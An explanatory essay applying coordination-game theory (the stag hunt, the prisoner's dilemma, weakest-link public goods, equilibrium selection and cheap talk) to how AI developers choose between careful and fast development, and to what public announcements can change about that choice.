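# Coordination failures among AI developers, and what publicly announced norms and signals do to them

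## What a coordination failure is, and when AI safety is one

A coordination failure is a stable outcome that every member of a group likes less than another possible stable outcome. The group stays there because each member is doing the best it can given what the others are doing, so it can happen without anyone being foolish or malicious. The idea comes from economics, where Cooper and John (1988) applied it to whole economies in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*.

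The companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, may be in this kind of situation. Each decides how long to test a model before release and whether to hold back one that looks dangerous. "Care" here means whatever a developer gives up in speed or money to make its systems safer. How much care is worth taking depends partly on what rivals do. A three-month delay puts a developer at little disadvantage if everyone delays, but possibly at a large one if nobody else does. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) opens with his appeal. Whether such an appeal can change anything depends on what kind of situation the developers are in, and game theory distinguishes the kinds fairly precisely.

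### Two developers, two choices

In economics, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In this example, two developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs represent everything a developer wants, including profit, reputation and avoiding disasters. The numbers are invented, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

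| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 9, 9 | 0, 7 |
| **A is fast** | 7, 0 | 5, 5 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the best result, given what the other player does. If B is careful, A gets 9 from care and 7 from speed, so A should be careful. If B is fast, A gets 0 from care and 5 from speed, so A should be fast. The same is true for B. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which everyone is playing a best response, so nobody gains by switching alone. This game has two equilibria, one where both developers are careful and one where both are fast. When one is careful and the other fast, either would gain by switching.

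Both developers prefer the careful outcome, with a payoff of 9 each, to the fast one, with a payoff of 5 each. Game theorists call the careful outcome payoff-dominant, which means it is better for every player than any other stable outcome. A coordination failure occurs if both developers end up going fast anyway. This game is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or only smaller prey alone.

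A developer might settle for 5 because the result of being careful depends on what the other developer does. A careful developer can end up with 0, while a fast one always gets at least 5. Being fast is therefore the secure action, the one whose worst possible result is least bad.

Most companies presumably consider more than the worst case, so let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B being careful. A then expects 9*p* from being careful and 7*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 + 2*p*, from going fast. Being careful is better for A only if 9*p* is larger than 5 + 2*p*, which requires *p* to be above 5/7, or about 71%. A developer who thinks its rival is 60% likely to be careful expects 5.4 from being careful and 6.2 from going fast. It therefore goes fast, even though it would prefer that both be careful and thinks its rival probably will be.

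In a symmetric game like this one, an outcome is risk-dominant if its action is the best choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action. At even odds, the expected payoff is 4.5 for care and 6 for speed, so the fast outcome is risk-dominant. The careful outcome is best for both players, but the fast one is safest for each, and the theory so far gives no reason to expect one over the other.

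### When reassurance stops working

The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if being fast against a careful rival yields 10 instead of 7, perhaps because the first company to market takes most of the customers. Speed then yields 5 + 5*p* on average, and care still yields 9*p*, so speed is better whatever the value of *p*. Even if A is certain that B will be careful, it gets 10 from speed and 9 from care. The only stable outcome that remains is for both developers to be fast and get 5 each, although both would prefer the 9 they would get if both were careful.

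The two games can look identical from outside, with two companies rushing and both saying they would rather not. In the stag hunt, company A rushes because it doubts that company B will hold back, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma A would rush even if it were certain that B would.

An announcement alone can change A's best response in the stag hunt, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose B says it will be careful, and this raises A's estimate of the chance that B will be careful from 60% to 75%. In the stag hunt, that is enough to change A's best response, even if B faces no penalty for breaking its word. In the prisoner's dilemma, A's best response stays the same however sincere the statement is and however firmly A believes it. Changing it requires different payoffs, which could come from a law, an enforceable contract, or the prospect of retaliation in later rounds.

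Even in the stag hunt, each developer has to become confident that the other will be careful, so it matters that an announcement is public. Suppose an engineer at B tells A in private that B plans to be careful. A becomes more confident in B. But B doesn't know that A has heard this, so B is no more confident in A, and A may suspect that B will back out. A public signal, such as a statement at a press conference, is information that all players receive and know the others have received. It can therefore do much more than a private conversation to create common knowledge, which means that everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

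Writers on AI disagree about which game the developers are in. The case for racing usually rests on a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lays out this case and disputes it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) The paper objects that racing raises risks that fall on the racer too, that the prize may be smaller than enthusiasts think, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. The first two objections would bring the 10 in the table back down. If it falls below 9, the game is a stag hunt again and reassurance becomes useful.

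In a bleaker case, the players have no shared interest in being careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a race in which two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn only 1 each. If one player is unsafe and the other safe, the unsafe one earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Game theorists call this ordering of payoffs Deadlock, since both players do better when both are unsafe than when both are safe. But over the race, unsafe players also build up a risk of losing everything. Before accounting for that risk, two safe players earn 59 over a whole race for every 68 that two unsafe players earn, so mutual safety is better for them only if the risk exceeds 9/68, or about 13%. Above that level the race is a social dilemma, though the unsafe move still earns more in each round.

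Two developers who disagree about the danger may therefore disagree about which game they are playing. A developer that puts the risk at 5% sees nothing to coordinate on. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, maps AI risks onto six games, including the stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. It seems right for developers to consider more than one game too.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces the temptation to be fast to three sources: discounting (gains now count for more than gains later), a shared hazard (part of the harm from a developer's speed falls on others) and a contest for the prize. Learning that a rival will be careful mostly affects the temptation that comes from the contest. A developer that is simply impatient, for example, would hurry even without a rival.

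### Three ways in which care adds up

In the first table, B's care makes A's care worthwhile. Economists call such choices strategic complements, because more care by one player makes care more worthwhile for the others. Cooper and John showed that strategic complements can produce several stable outcomes, often ones that everybody ranks in the same order. They can also produce a multiplier, in which a small change by one player grows as the others respond to it. With strategic substitutes, more care by one player makes care less worthwhile for the others, so a developer that announces great care gives its rivals a reason to take less.

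Whether care is a complement or a substitute depends a good deal on how separate efforts combine into safety for everyone. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) adds two alternatives to the usual assumption that contributions to a public good add up: a weakest-link rule, under which only the smallest contribution counts, and a best-shot rule, under which only the largest does. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) works out the parties' best responses when the good is a computer system's reliability and each party weighs the value of a working system against the effort it puts in.

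Suppose, for example, that A would want 4 units of care if left to itself and B would want 6, because B has more to lose from a failure relative to its costs.

- **Total effort.** Each developer tops up what the other provides until the sum reaches the level it wants. The only stable outcome has B providing 6 and A nothing. Care is a substitute, and A rides free.
- **Weakest link.** Care above the other developer's level is wasted, so each matches the other up to its own limit. Every common level from 0 to 4 is stable, and both developers like 4 best. Care is a complement, and the pair can get stuck anywhere below 4. With many players this becomes the weakest-link game, also called the minimum-effort game, a standard of the experimental laboratory.
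- **Best shot.** One good effort is enough for everybody. Varian treats this case as equivalent to total effort: B does the work and A rides free.

Varian also considered what happens if one party moves first and the other can see its choice. Under the weakest link, this helps because the first mover knows that the second will match it and so has no reason to stop short of 4. Only the best of the stable outcomes then remains. Under total effort, a visible first move never raises reliability and may lower it. If B goes first, it may choose 0, knowing that A will then provide 4, and the total falls from 6 to 4.

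Hirshleifer expected public goods to be less undersupplied under the weakest-link rule than under the ordinary sum, and more undersupplied under best shot. He thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on each person doing their part. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, reported experiments that supported these predictions. But their subjects chose in sequence, and Varian's theory predicts only the good outcome in that case. The results are therefore weak evidence about how companies behave when they must choose before they can see what their rivals have done.

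Different AI risks fit different rules. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, puts basic safety capabilities and monitoring under the weakest-link rule, since unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone, much as an outbreak in one country can spread to others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the industry itself, arguing that one careless developer could devastate it by provoking public anger and heavy regulation. Technical breakthroughs look more like the best-shot rule, because if one laboratory finds a reliable way to verify what a model will do, others can copy it. AI Impacts (2016), writing about governments rather than companies, grouped the technical problems of safe AI with asteroid defence, where one capable actor may do the job alone. It classed avoiding a race separately, as "mutual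 restraint", where the good consists of everyone refraining from something.

Blomquist and colleagues count the development of common assessment standards as aggregate effort, the total of what many parties put in. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a 2026 model of firms that build products on a provider's AI system, gives a clearer case of substitution. In the model, each firm aims for a certain level of safety and pays only for what the provider's investment doesn't already supply. When the provider does more, the firms do less, though the combined level of safety doesn't fall.

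The pure weakest-link model is probably too extreme for catastrophes. Suppose that either of two developers, A and B, could independently cause a disaster, and that A can cut its own chance of causing one by 10 percentage points. If B is perfectly safe, the chance of avoiding disaster rises by the full 10 points. If B has an even chance of causing a disaster, it rises by only 5. A's care is still a complement to B's, but B's recklessness halves the value of A's care instead of eliminating it.

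The game developers are in depends on both how their safety efforts combine to prevent harm and the private reward for arriving first. If that reward is large enough, they face a prisoner's dilemma even when the danger is weakest-link.

### Payoffs that can be changed

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield were researchers at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), an early and much-cited attempt to apply these ideas to AI companies. Their example of responsible publication was the staged release of GPT-2, a language model that is now very old.

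The paper notes that companies in most industries have reasons to make safe products, because customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators impose rules. It argues that these pressures are weaker in AI, because customers can't judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and regulators lack the information to write good rules. Competition makes matters worse. When one company cuts its spending on safety to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to cut as well. This can go on until winning is barely worthwhile. The paper concludes that responsible development is a collective action problem if the companies themselves would prefer a safer standard. Drug companies also gain from being early but don't race to the bottom in this way. The explanation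 the paper considers most plausible is that law, regulation and the market have already made them bear the costs of unsafe products.

"Collective action problem" is a looser term than "coordination failure." Askell and colleagues define it as a situation in which each company thinks it best to cut corners given what it expects the others to do. This definition covers both the prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt in which trust is low. The race to the bottom they describe has a single equilibrium, like the prisoner's dilemma. But they add that companies interact repeatedly, and that the threat of retaliation and the promise of reciprocity can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt.

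They name five factors that favour cooperation. One is High Trust, which is a higher *p*. The other four each correspond to one number in the payoff table. The table below changes each number by 3 points for both developers and shows how confident in its rival a developer must then be for care to be its best choice.

| Change | Stag hunt (fast against careful pays 7) | Prisoner's dilemma (fast against careful pays 10) |
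|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | no confidence is enough |
| Shared Upside: both careful pays 3 more | 50% | 71% |
| Low Exposure: careful against fast pays 3 more | 50% | no confidence is enough |
| Low Advantage: fast against careful pays 3 less | 50% | 71% |
| Shared Downside: both fast pays 3 less | 50% | no confidence is enough |

All of these changes help in the stag hunt, and by the same amount, but only two of them help in the prisoner's dilemma, namely those that make joining a careful rival better for a developer than exploiting it. This supports a remark by Askell and colleagues that the stag hunt is the easier problem, because whatever solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but not the reverse.

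OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary for general readers, gives examples from other industries. A maker of USB connectors gains nothing by departing from the standard, because its plugs wouldn't fit (Low Advantage). Electronics firms had to give up lead solder to sell in the European Union, so a firm that complied had little to fear from one that didn't (Low Exposure). After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, American nuclear operators set up and funded a body to inspect one another's plants, because another accident would have hurt them all (Shared Downside).

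Askell and colleagues argue that companies may share a worry about safety without this being common knowledge, and fail to act on it because none of them knows that the others share it. They cite the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, whose many signatories committed to avoiding an arms race, as a way to steady expectations. They also warn that both trust and distrust can reinforce themselves, and that hostile talk about a race may help cause one.

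The argument has weaknesses, several of which the paper acknowledges. It assumes that the first company to market gains at least a moderate advantage, but in many markets later entrants have done better. Competition can also make companies more careful. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, firms that compete on safety invest more in it, although competition also reduces the profits that fund the investment. The model also assumes that each company perfectly understands what the other does and says. Real developers can't easily check how much testing a rival has done, or whether it is keeping to a vaguely worded agreement. In the stag hunt above, a promise of care helps only if it makes the other company more than 71% confident that the promise will be kept.

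## Theory: which stable outcome players should be expected to reach

Under the weakest-link rule, a group gets only as much safety as its least careful member provides. Crawford's *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (1997) compares this to a faculty meeting that can't start until everybody has arrived. Everyone would like to start on time, but nobody wants to wait, so each person tries to arrive when the last one does. Everyone arriving on time is stable, and so is everyone arriving ten minutes late. Economists have proposed several theories of which outcome such a group will reach, which disagree mainly because they assume different things about what players believe.

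### The weakest-link game

Each of *n* players chooses a level of effort and earns

payoff = *a* × (lowest effort in the group) − *b* × (own effort) + constant

Each player gains *a* when the lowest effort rises by one unit and loses *b* for each unit of their own effort, where *a* > *b* > 0.

Any level of effort is an equilibrium if all players choose it. A player who then raises their effort by one unit loses *b* and gains nothing, because the lowest effort hasn't changed. Lowering it by one unit gains the player *b* but also reduces the lowest effort, which loses them the larger amount *a*. This is true for any number of players. At a common effort *e*, each player earns (*a* − *b*)*e* plus the constant, so everyone prefers a higher common level.

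Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, ran the best-known experiment on this game. By Crawford's account, their subjects chose whole numbers from 1 to 7, with *a* = $0.20, *b* = $0.10 and a constant of $0.60. Each player earns $1.30 per round if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 earns $0.10.

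Game theorists' standard tests for ruling out implausible equilibria cannot narrow down the equilibria here, because all of them are strict and strict equilibria pass every such test. An equilibrium is strict if any player who changes strategy alone ends up worse off.

### Why large groups need more confidence

Suppose there are only two levels of effort, one unit apart. High effort costs an extra *b* whatever happens, and it brings in an extra *a* only if all the other players also choose high. If each of them does so with probability *q*, independently of the rest, the chance that all *n* − 1 do is *q* multiplied by itself *n* − 1 times. High effort therefore pays only if

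*q*^(*n*−1) > *b*/*a*

With *b*/*a* = 0.5, a player needs *q* above 0.50 with one partner, above 0.84 in a group of 5, and above about 0.95 in a group of 15. A developer that is 90% sure of each of 14 rivals should expect all of them to be careful only 23% of the time. Even with *b*/*a* = 0.1, where a player gives up only a tenth of what care can bring in, a member of a group of 15 still has to be about 85% sure of each of the others.

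The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that rivals choose independently. AI companies read the same news and hire from the same pool of researchers, so their choices may well be correlated. If all 14 rivals were certain to make the same choice, they would amount to a single rival, and a 50% chance that they are careful would be enough. So a developer needs to estimate how correlated the others' choices are, as well as how trustworthy each one is.

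### The best outcome or the safest action

The most optimistic theory is that players will reach the payoff-dominant outcome. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten gave payoff dominance priority in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. One argument for the theory, which goes back to Thomas Schelling, is that the players all know they would agree on the best outcome if they could meet, so they should be able to reach it without meeting.

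In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) think this comes close to assuming that a group reasons like one person. They ask whether the reader would take a bet that pays $10,000 if a stranger takes a similar bet and costs $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both gain if both accept, but accepting makes sense only for someone at least 90% sure that the stranger will accept too. They suspect that many people would hesitate even after talking to the stranger.

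Payoff dominance also predicts the same outcome, the highest effort, for every weakest-link game. It predicts this for two players whose effort uses up almost none of the benefit it can bring, and for a thousand players whose effort uses up 99% of it, which is hard to believe. Harsanyi himself later changed his mind and made risk dominance the deciding criterion. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), he measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, uses this to estimate how probable each equilibrium is, and picks the most probable.

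The pessimistic theory is the maximin rule, under which each player picks the secure action. In the weakest-link game, the worst case is always that someone else chooses the minimum effort, and then any extra effort is wasted. The rule therefore recommends the lowest effort in every group, for any positive *b*. A developer following it would choose the lowest effort even if there were a 99% chance that its only rival would be careful. Such caution makes sense against an opponent who wants the player to fail, but players in a weakest-link game have no reason to want that.

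A third possibility is that players repeat what they did last time. *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1991) tests this principle, precedent, alongside payoff dominance and security. Precedent can't explain what players do in the first round, because they have no earlier round to follow.

### Risk dominance in groups

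Risk dominance sits between the two extremes because it takes account of how much a player loses by a mistake. With two players and two levels of effort, a player who alone leaves the low-effort outcome loses *b*, and one who alone leaves the high-effort outcome loses *a* − *b*. The risk-dominant outcome is the one with the larger loss, which is low effort when *b*/*a* is above one half. In the earlier example of two developers, the losses are 5 from leaving the fast outcome and 2 from leaving the careful one, so the fast outcome is risk-dominant.

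Goeree and Holt (2005) point out in *An experimental study of costly coordination* that there is no agreement on how to extend this idea to larger groups. Van Damme and Carlsson compare several proposals, all of which give a cut-off of one half for two players. Each proposal predicts low effort above its cut-off and high effort below it.

Werner Güth's proposal has each player assume that the others will all make the same choice, which reduces a game with any number of players to a two-player game. Güth and Kalkofen instead had each player assume that the others choose by independent coin tosses. Harsanyi and Selten's own version, which they ranked below payoff dominance, uses an outside observer who supposes that each player expects the others to be all high or all low. The observer treats every probability a player might assign to "all high" as equally likely. A player chooses low if that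 probability is below *b*/*a*, so the observer expects each player to choose low with probability *b*/*a*. The players then adopt this forecast and choose their best response to it.

These are all guesses about how people might think when they have no evidence about one another. The theory of global games is an attempt to derive players' beliefs from the information they have.

### Slight doubt about the payoffs

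In a global game, players are slightly unsure of the payoffs, and each has its own slightly inaccurate information about them. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, showed that in two-player, two-action games this small uncertainty leaves only one outcome, the risk-dominant one.

Suppose a careful developer gets a payoff of 1 if the other is also careful and 0 if not, while a developer that chooses speed gets *x* whatever the other does. Neither knows *x* exactly, but each has an estimate, and the other's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower.

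1. A developer whose estimate is above 1 goes fast, because even mutual care wouldn't pay as much.
2. A developer whose estimate is just below 1 knows that its rival has about an even chance of having a higher estimate, and so of going fast. Care is then worth only about 0.5, and this developer goes fast too.
3. Both can work out step 2, so a developer with a slightly lower estimate faces the same problem. The argument repeats itself down to 0.5, where care at even odds is finally worth as much as speed.
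4. A similar argument runs upwards from estimates below 0, where care is better whatever the rival does. It also stops at 0.5.

Each developer therefore goes fast if its estimate is above 0.5 and is careful if it is below. This holds however small the errors in the estimates are. Both developers may be certain that *x* is about 0.6, and therefore that mutual care would be better for both, and still go fast because they lack common knowledge. Each has to worry about what the other thinks it thinks, and this chain of worries eventually reaches a developer that would go fast whatever the other did.

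With *n* developers, one whose estimate is exactly at the threshold is equally likely to have any rank in the group, from the highest estimate to the lowest. The number of rivals who will be careful is therefore equally likely to be anything from none to all of them, so the chance that all of them will be careful is 1/*n*. Van Damme and Carlsson show in their paper on stag hunts that 1/*n* is the cut-off for *b*/*a* when success requires everybody.

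| Theory | What a player assumes about the others | Cut-off, 2 players | 5 players | 15 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance | All aim for the outcome best for everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Güth | All do the same thing, with even odds on which | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance | Each separately chooses low with probability *b*/*a* | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Global games | Any number of careful players is equally likely | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
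| Güth and Kalkofen | Each tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.00006 |
| Maximin | At least one does the worst possible thing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If *b*/*a* is 0.1, for example, a group of 15 should choose high effort according to Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance and low effort according to global games.

The global-games argument works only if some developer can imagine both a prize so large that racing is right whatever the others do, and a danger so great that taking care is right whatever they do. Given how much people in AI disagree about the prize and the danger, this doesn't seem far-fetched. The result is weaker with more than two players or actions. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* extends it to any number of each and still finds a single outcome, but that outcome may depend on fine details of the errors in players' information. Morris, Rob and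 Shin (1995), in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*, offer another way to analyze games with many actions. They call an equilibrium *p*-dominant if each player should do its part whenever it thinks the others will do theirs with probability at least *p*. If *p* is low enough, given how information is spread among the players, that equilibrium is the only one left.

Information that everyone shares can make multiple stable outcomes possible again. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007) describes a recurring criticism that the prediction of a single outcome depends on how precise private information is relative to public information, which is hard to argue about without knowing what these signals are in real life.

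The result also depends on what the players are unsure about. In the example, they are unsure about a fact that affects them all. Van Damme and Carlsson also consider hunters who may each independently come across a hare too tempting to ignore. If each has a small chance *ε* of this, everyone else can keep hunting the stag as long as (1 − *ε*)^(*n*−1) is at least the ordinary payoff from going alone. Both the good and bad outcomes are then still possible, so this kind of doubt doesn't settle which one the group will reach. But in a large group it can make the good outcome impossible. With 15 players and a payoff of 0.5 for going alone, cooperation can survive a 1% chance of temptation but not a 5% chance. For developers, private temptations might be a cash shortage or an impatient investor.

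### Players who make mistakes

Simon Anderson, Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt took a different approach, in which players know the payoffs but don't always choose the best action. It starts from a potential function, a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player changes its effort. For the weakest-link game it is

*V* = *a* × (lowest effort) − *b* × (sum of everyone's efforts)

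If all players choose the same effort *e*, this becomes (*a* − *nb*)*e*, which is largest at the highest effort when *n* × (*b*/*a*) is below 1 and at the lowest effort when it is above 1. The global game has the same cut-off, although this argument doesn't involve uncertainty about payoffs. With *b*/*a* = 0.5, two players are exactly at the cut-off, and for any larger group the expression is largest at the lowest effort.

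Total earnings always rise with common effort, since *a* is larger than *b*. But the potential counts the benefit only once while including every player's costs, so in a large group it can be highest where total earnings are lowest.

Players in the theory are not trying to maximise *V*, so something else must explain why a group would end up at its maximum. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Minimum-effort coordination games*, assume that players choose better actions more often than worse ones, but with some randomness, which is set by an error parameter *μ*. The probability of choosing an effort level is proportional to exp(expected payoff/*μ*). If *μ* is very large, choices are almost random, and as *μ* falls towards zero, players nearly always choose the best action. In a logit equilibrium, everyone chooses this way and has correct expectations about how often the others choose each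 effort level.

As in the earlier calculation about group size, a small increase in effort from level *e* raises the group's minimum only if every other player is above *e*. If each is above it with probability *q*, the expected gain per unit of added effort is *a* × *q*^(*n*−1) − *b*. In a large group, even rare mistakes by others make this negative, so players lower their effort slightly, which makes low choices even more common.

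Anderson and colleagues prove that the weakest-link game has only one logit equilibrium, which approaches the outcome that maximises *V* as errors vanish. While errors remain, the theory predicts a spread of efforts, and Goeree and Holt explain that this spread moves down when the cost of effort rises. In theories where players simply respond to the minimum they last saw, a change in cost makes no difference as long as *b* stays below *a*. *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium*, by the same three economists, also describes how players could reach the equilibrium without much calculation. They shift their choices in whichever direction raises their payoff, with random errors, and this process is stable in games with a potential function.

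The potential result depends on players actually making mistakes. *Coordinating under incomplete information* (Asheim and Yoo, 2007) replaces the mistakes with private information: each player knows its own benefit from the public good but not the others', and the benefits are independent. As this uncertainty shrinks, the theory again allows the whole range of outcomes, from the lowest effort to the highest. For the potential result to apply to AI developers, a company that means to be careful must therefore sometimes fail to be, for instance because a test misses something. That seems a safe assumption, although a company can also notice and correct its mistakes, which the simplest version of the theory leaves out.

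### Copying and learning

Evolutionary theories require even less of the players. They assume that successful strategies spread, either because players imitate them or because players who use other strategies drop out. If players occasionally make mistakes, a population playing a two-player, two-action game spends most of its time at the risk-dominant outcome in the long run. No equally general result exists for larger games.

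Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, used the biologist John Maynard Smith's idea of evolutionary stability to explain why some strict equilibria last and others don't. The payoffs from the 1990 experiment illustrate this. If everyone chooses 7, each earns $1.30. If one player drops to 6, that player earns $1.20 and everyone else earns $1.10. Players who copy the highest earner will then choose 6 too, and the same process can repeat down to 1. This would be a particular danger among companies that judge themselves against their rivals. However, it happens only when everyone's payoff depends on the lowest choice in the whole group. In a large population that meets in pairs, one player's drop lowers earnings only within that pair, and the rest still earn $1.30.

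*Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2025) shows that a group may never settle on one action, although most of these theories assume it will. In the paper's main model, members of a large population meet at random to play a two-action coordination game. Newcomers observe a sample of other players' actions and choose the best response to it. If all newcomers observe the same number of actions, and more than one, the population almost always ends up coordinated. If some observe only a few actions and others observe very many, disagreement can last indefinitely.

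Suppose two careful companies earn 1.2 each when they meet, two fast ones earn 1 each, and a mismatched pair earns nothing. A company then does best by being careful if at least 45% of the others are careful. Suppose also that 40% of newcomers know the true share of careful companies, while the other 60% each see only two companies. If a third of the population is careful, the informed newcomers all choose to be fast. Five in nine of the others see at least one careful company and choose to be careful, because one in two is above 45%. Five ninths of 60% is a third, so the share of careful companies stays at a third, and it returns there after small disturbances. At that share, nearly half of all meetings are mismatches.

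A few AI laboratories that watch each other closely are very different from the large population of strangers in the model. Still, the model is a reason to doubt that an industry must end up with one common standard, especially if new companies keep entering without knowing much about what the others do.

### Where theory runs out

Crawford concluded that theory alone won't settle which equilibrium people reach. Players in the same position, with the same preferences and information, can still expect different things of one another, and the payoffs don't determine how widely their expectations differ. He cited Schelling's remark that working out coordination by pure theory is like trying to prove by logic that a joke must be funny.

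His own model allows for these differences. Players begin with varied expectations and adjust as they see what happens. Their uncertainty about each other eventually disappears, but by then it has pushed the group up or down, and the group stays at the level it has reached. The model gives probabilities for the various outcomes rather than predicting a single one. Two groups with identical payoffs can end up with different standards of care because a few members happened to start differently.

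## Theory: what a public announcement can change

If a group's standard of care depends partly on what its members happen to expect at the start, an early public statement could make a large difference, even if it contains no information about AI.

### Announcements that reveal nothing

Thomas Schelling explored this possibility in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if they matched a partner they couldn't talk to. Neither answer is better, but 31 of 44 people chose heads. He also asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't arrange it beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Such an answer is a focal point, an option that people choose because it stands out and they expect others to notice it too. According to the background paper for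 the 2005 economics Nobel Prize, which Schelling shared with Robert Aumann, he shifted the focus of game theory from pure conflict to situations that mix conflicting and common interests. Competition between AI developers probably mixes the two as well.

An announcement can create a focal point. Suppose the chair of an industry conference says that companies should test new models for three months. Everyone in the hall knows that the chair has no evidence for three months rather than two or four, but they also know that everyone else heard the announcement. A company that wants to test for the same length of time as its rivals now has an obvious candidate.

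Economists call a signal like this a sunspot. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) traces the name to William Jevons, who believed that real sunspots affected the farm economy. The paper also cites Michael Chwe's *Rational Ritual* (2001), which found that advertisers pay more per viewer to reach large audiences, especially for products with a strong social side. Ads for these products presumably work better when each viewer knows that many others are watching.

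People can also coordinate without an announcement. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), described a convention as a pattern that people follow because they expect one another to, when a different pattern would have worked as well. *The Stag Hunt*, a book about the game, uses David Hume's older example of two men who row a boat together, though neither has promised the other anything, because a man who rows alone gets nowhere.

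Lewis thought the meanings of signals were conventions too. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) builds on Lewis's model. In that model, a sender sees how a coin has landed and sends one of two arbitrary messages to a receiver, who has to work out the result. Either message could stand for heads, and with some feedback the pair settle on which one does. A phrase such as "adequately tested" likewise means whatever companies and their audiences have come to expect it to mean.

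Inherited focal points are often poor ones. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together. Any of three restaurants in town would be worth 3 to each of them and the diner at the station only 1, but people in town usually meet at the diner. If Susan and Roberto don't talk, they may well end up there. If Susan says she is going to the second restaurant, Roberto will go there too. So talk can replace a poor focal point with a better one, at least if nobody has a reason to lie.

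### When a promise of care is worth believing

Developers may have a reason to lie. Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that an agreement to play the better outcome of a stag hunt gives the players no information about what they will do. His payoffs were 9, 8, 7 and 0, but the objection also applies to the two developers in the earlier example, whose payoffs were 9, 7, 5 and 0. A developer that plans to be fast gets 7 if its rival is careful and 5 if its rival is fast, so it promises to be careful in the hope that its rival will be. A developer that does plan to be careful makes the same promise, so the rival can't tell from the promise which kind of developer it faces.

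Farrell and Rabin use two tests for such messages. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. "We will be careful" is not self-signalling, but it is self-committing, because a developer whose rival responds with care gets 9 from care and only 7 from speed. In the prisoner's dilemma, where speed against a careful rival yields 10, the promise fails both tests.

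The promise fails the first test in the stag hunt only because a fast developer gets a higher payoff against a careful rival than against a fast one. If its payoff against a careful rival were 4 instead of 7, perhaps because customers would leave for the careful company, a developer that meant to be fast would prefer a fast rival and have no reason to pretend to be careful.

Joseph Farrell, who knew of Aumann's argument before Aumann published it, replied in 1988 that it was compelling if the speaker has already chosen its action, but much less clear if the speaker chooses afterwards. Schlag and Vida (2013), in *Commitments, Intentions, Truth and Nash Equilibria*, turned this into a formal model in which players believe a message whenever the speaker would have no incentive to lie if believed. A player who speaks before choosing can promise care, expect care in return, and then do best by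 keeping the promise. A player who has already chosen speed still gains by claiming to have chosen care, so the listener ignores the claim and both outcomes remain possible.

Schlag and Vida also construct a game in which talk about intentions can fail and talk about choices already made succeeds, so promises don't always work better. Each player in the game has three actions, and a single outcome is best for both.

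For AI companies, the distinction is between a promise to test the next model thoroughly and a claim to have tested the current one. Making the promise can give the company a reason to keep it, while the claim needs some kind of outside check. But companies buy chips and make commitments to customers long before they release a model, so a company may in practice have already made a decision that it talks about as if it were still open.

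Aumann's argument also assumes that every developer that means to be fast will lie. Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that B means to be careful, and that B would certainly announce it if so. If B would make the same announcement when it meant to be fast, A's estimate stays at 60%, below the 71% that makes care worthwhile. But if B would lie less than 60% of the time when it meant to be fast, the announcement raises A's estimate above 71%, so B needs to be only fairly honest for the announcement to work.

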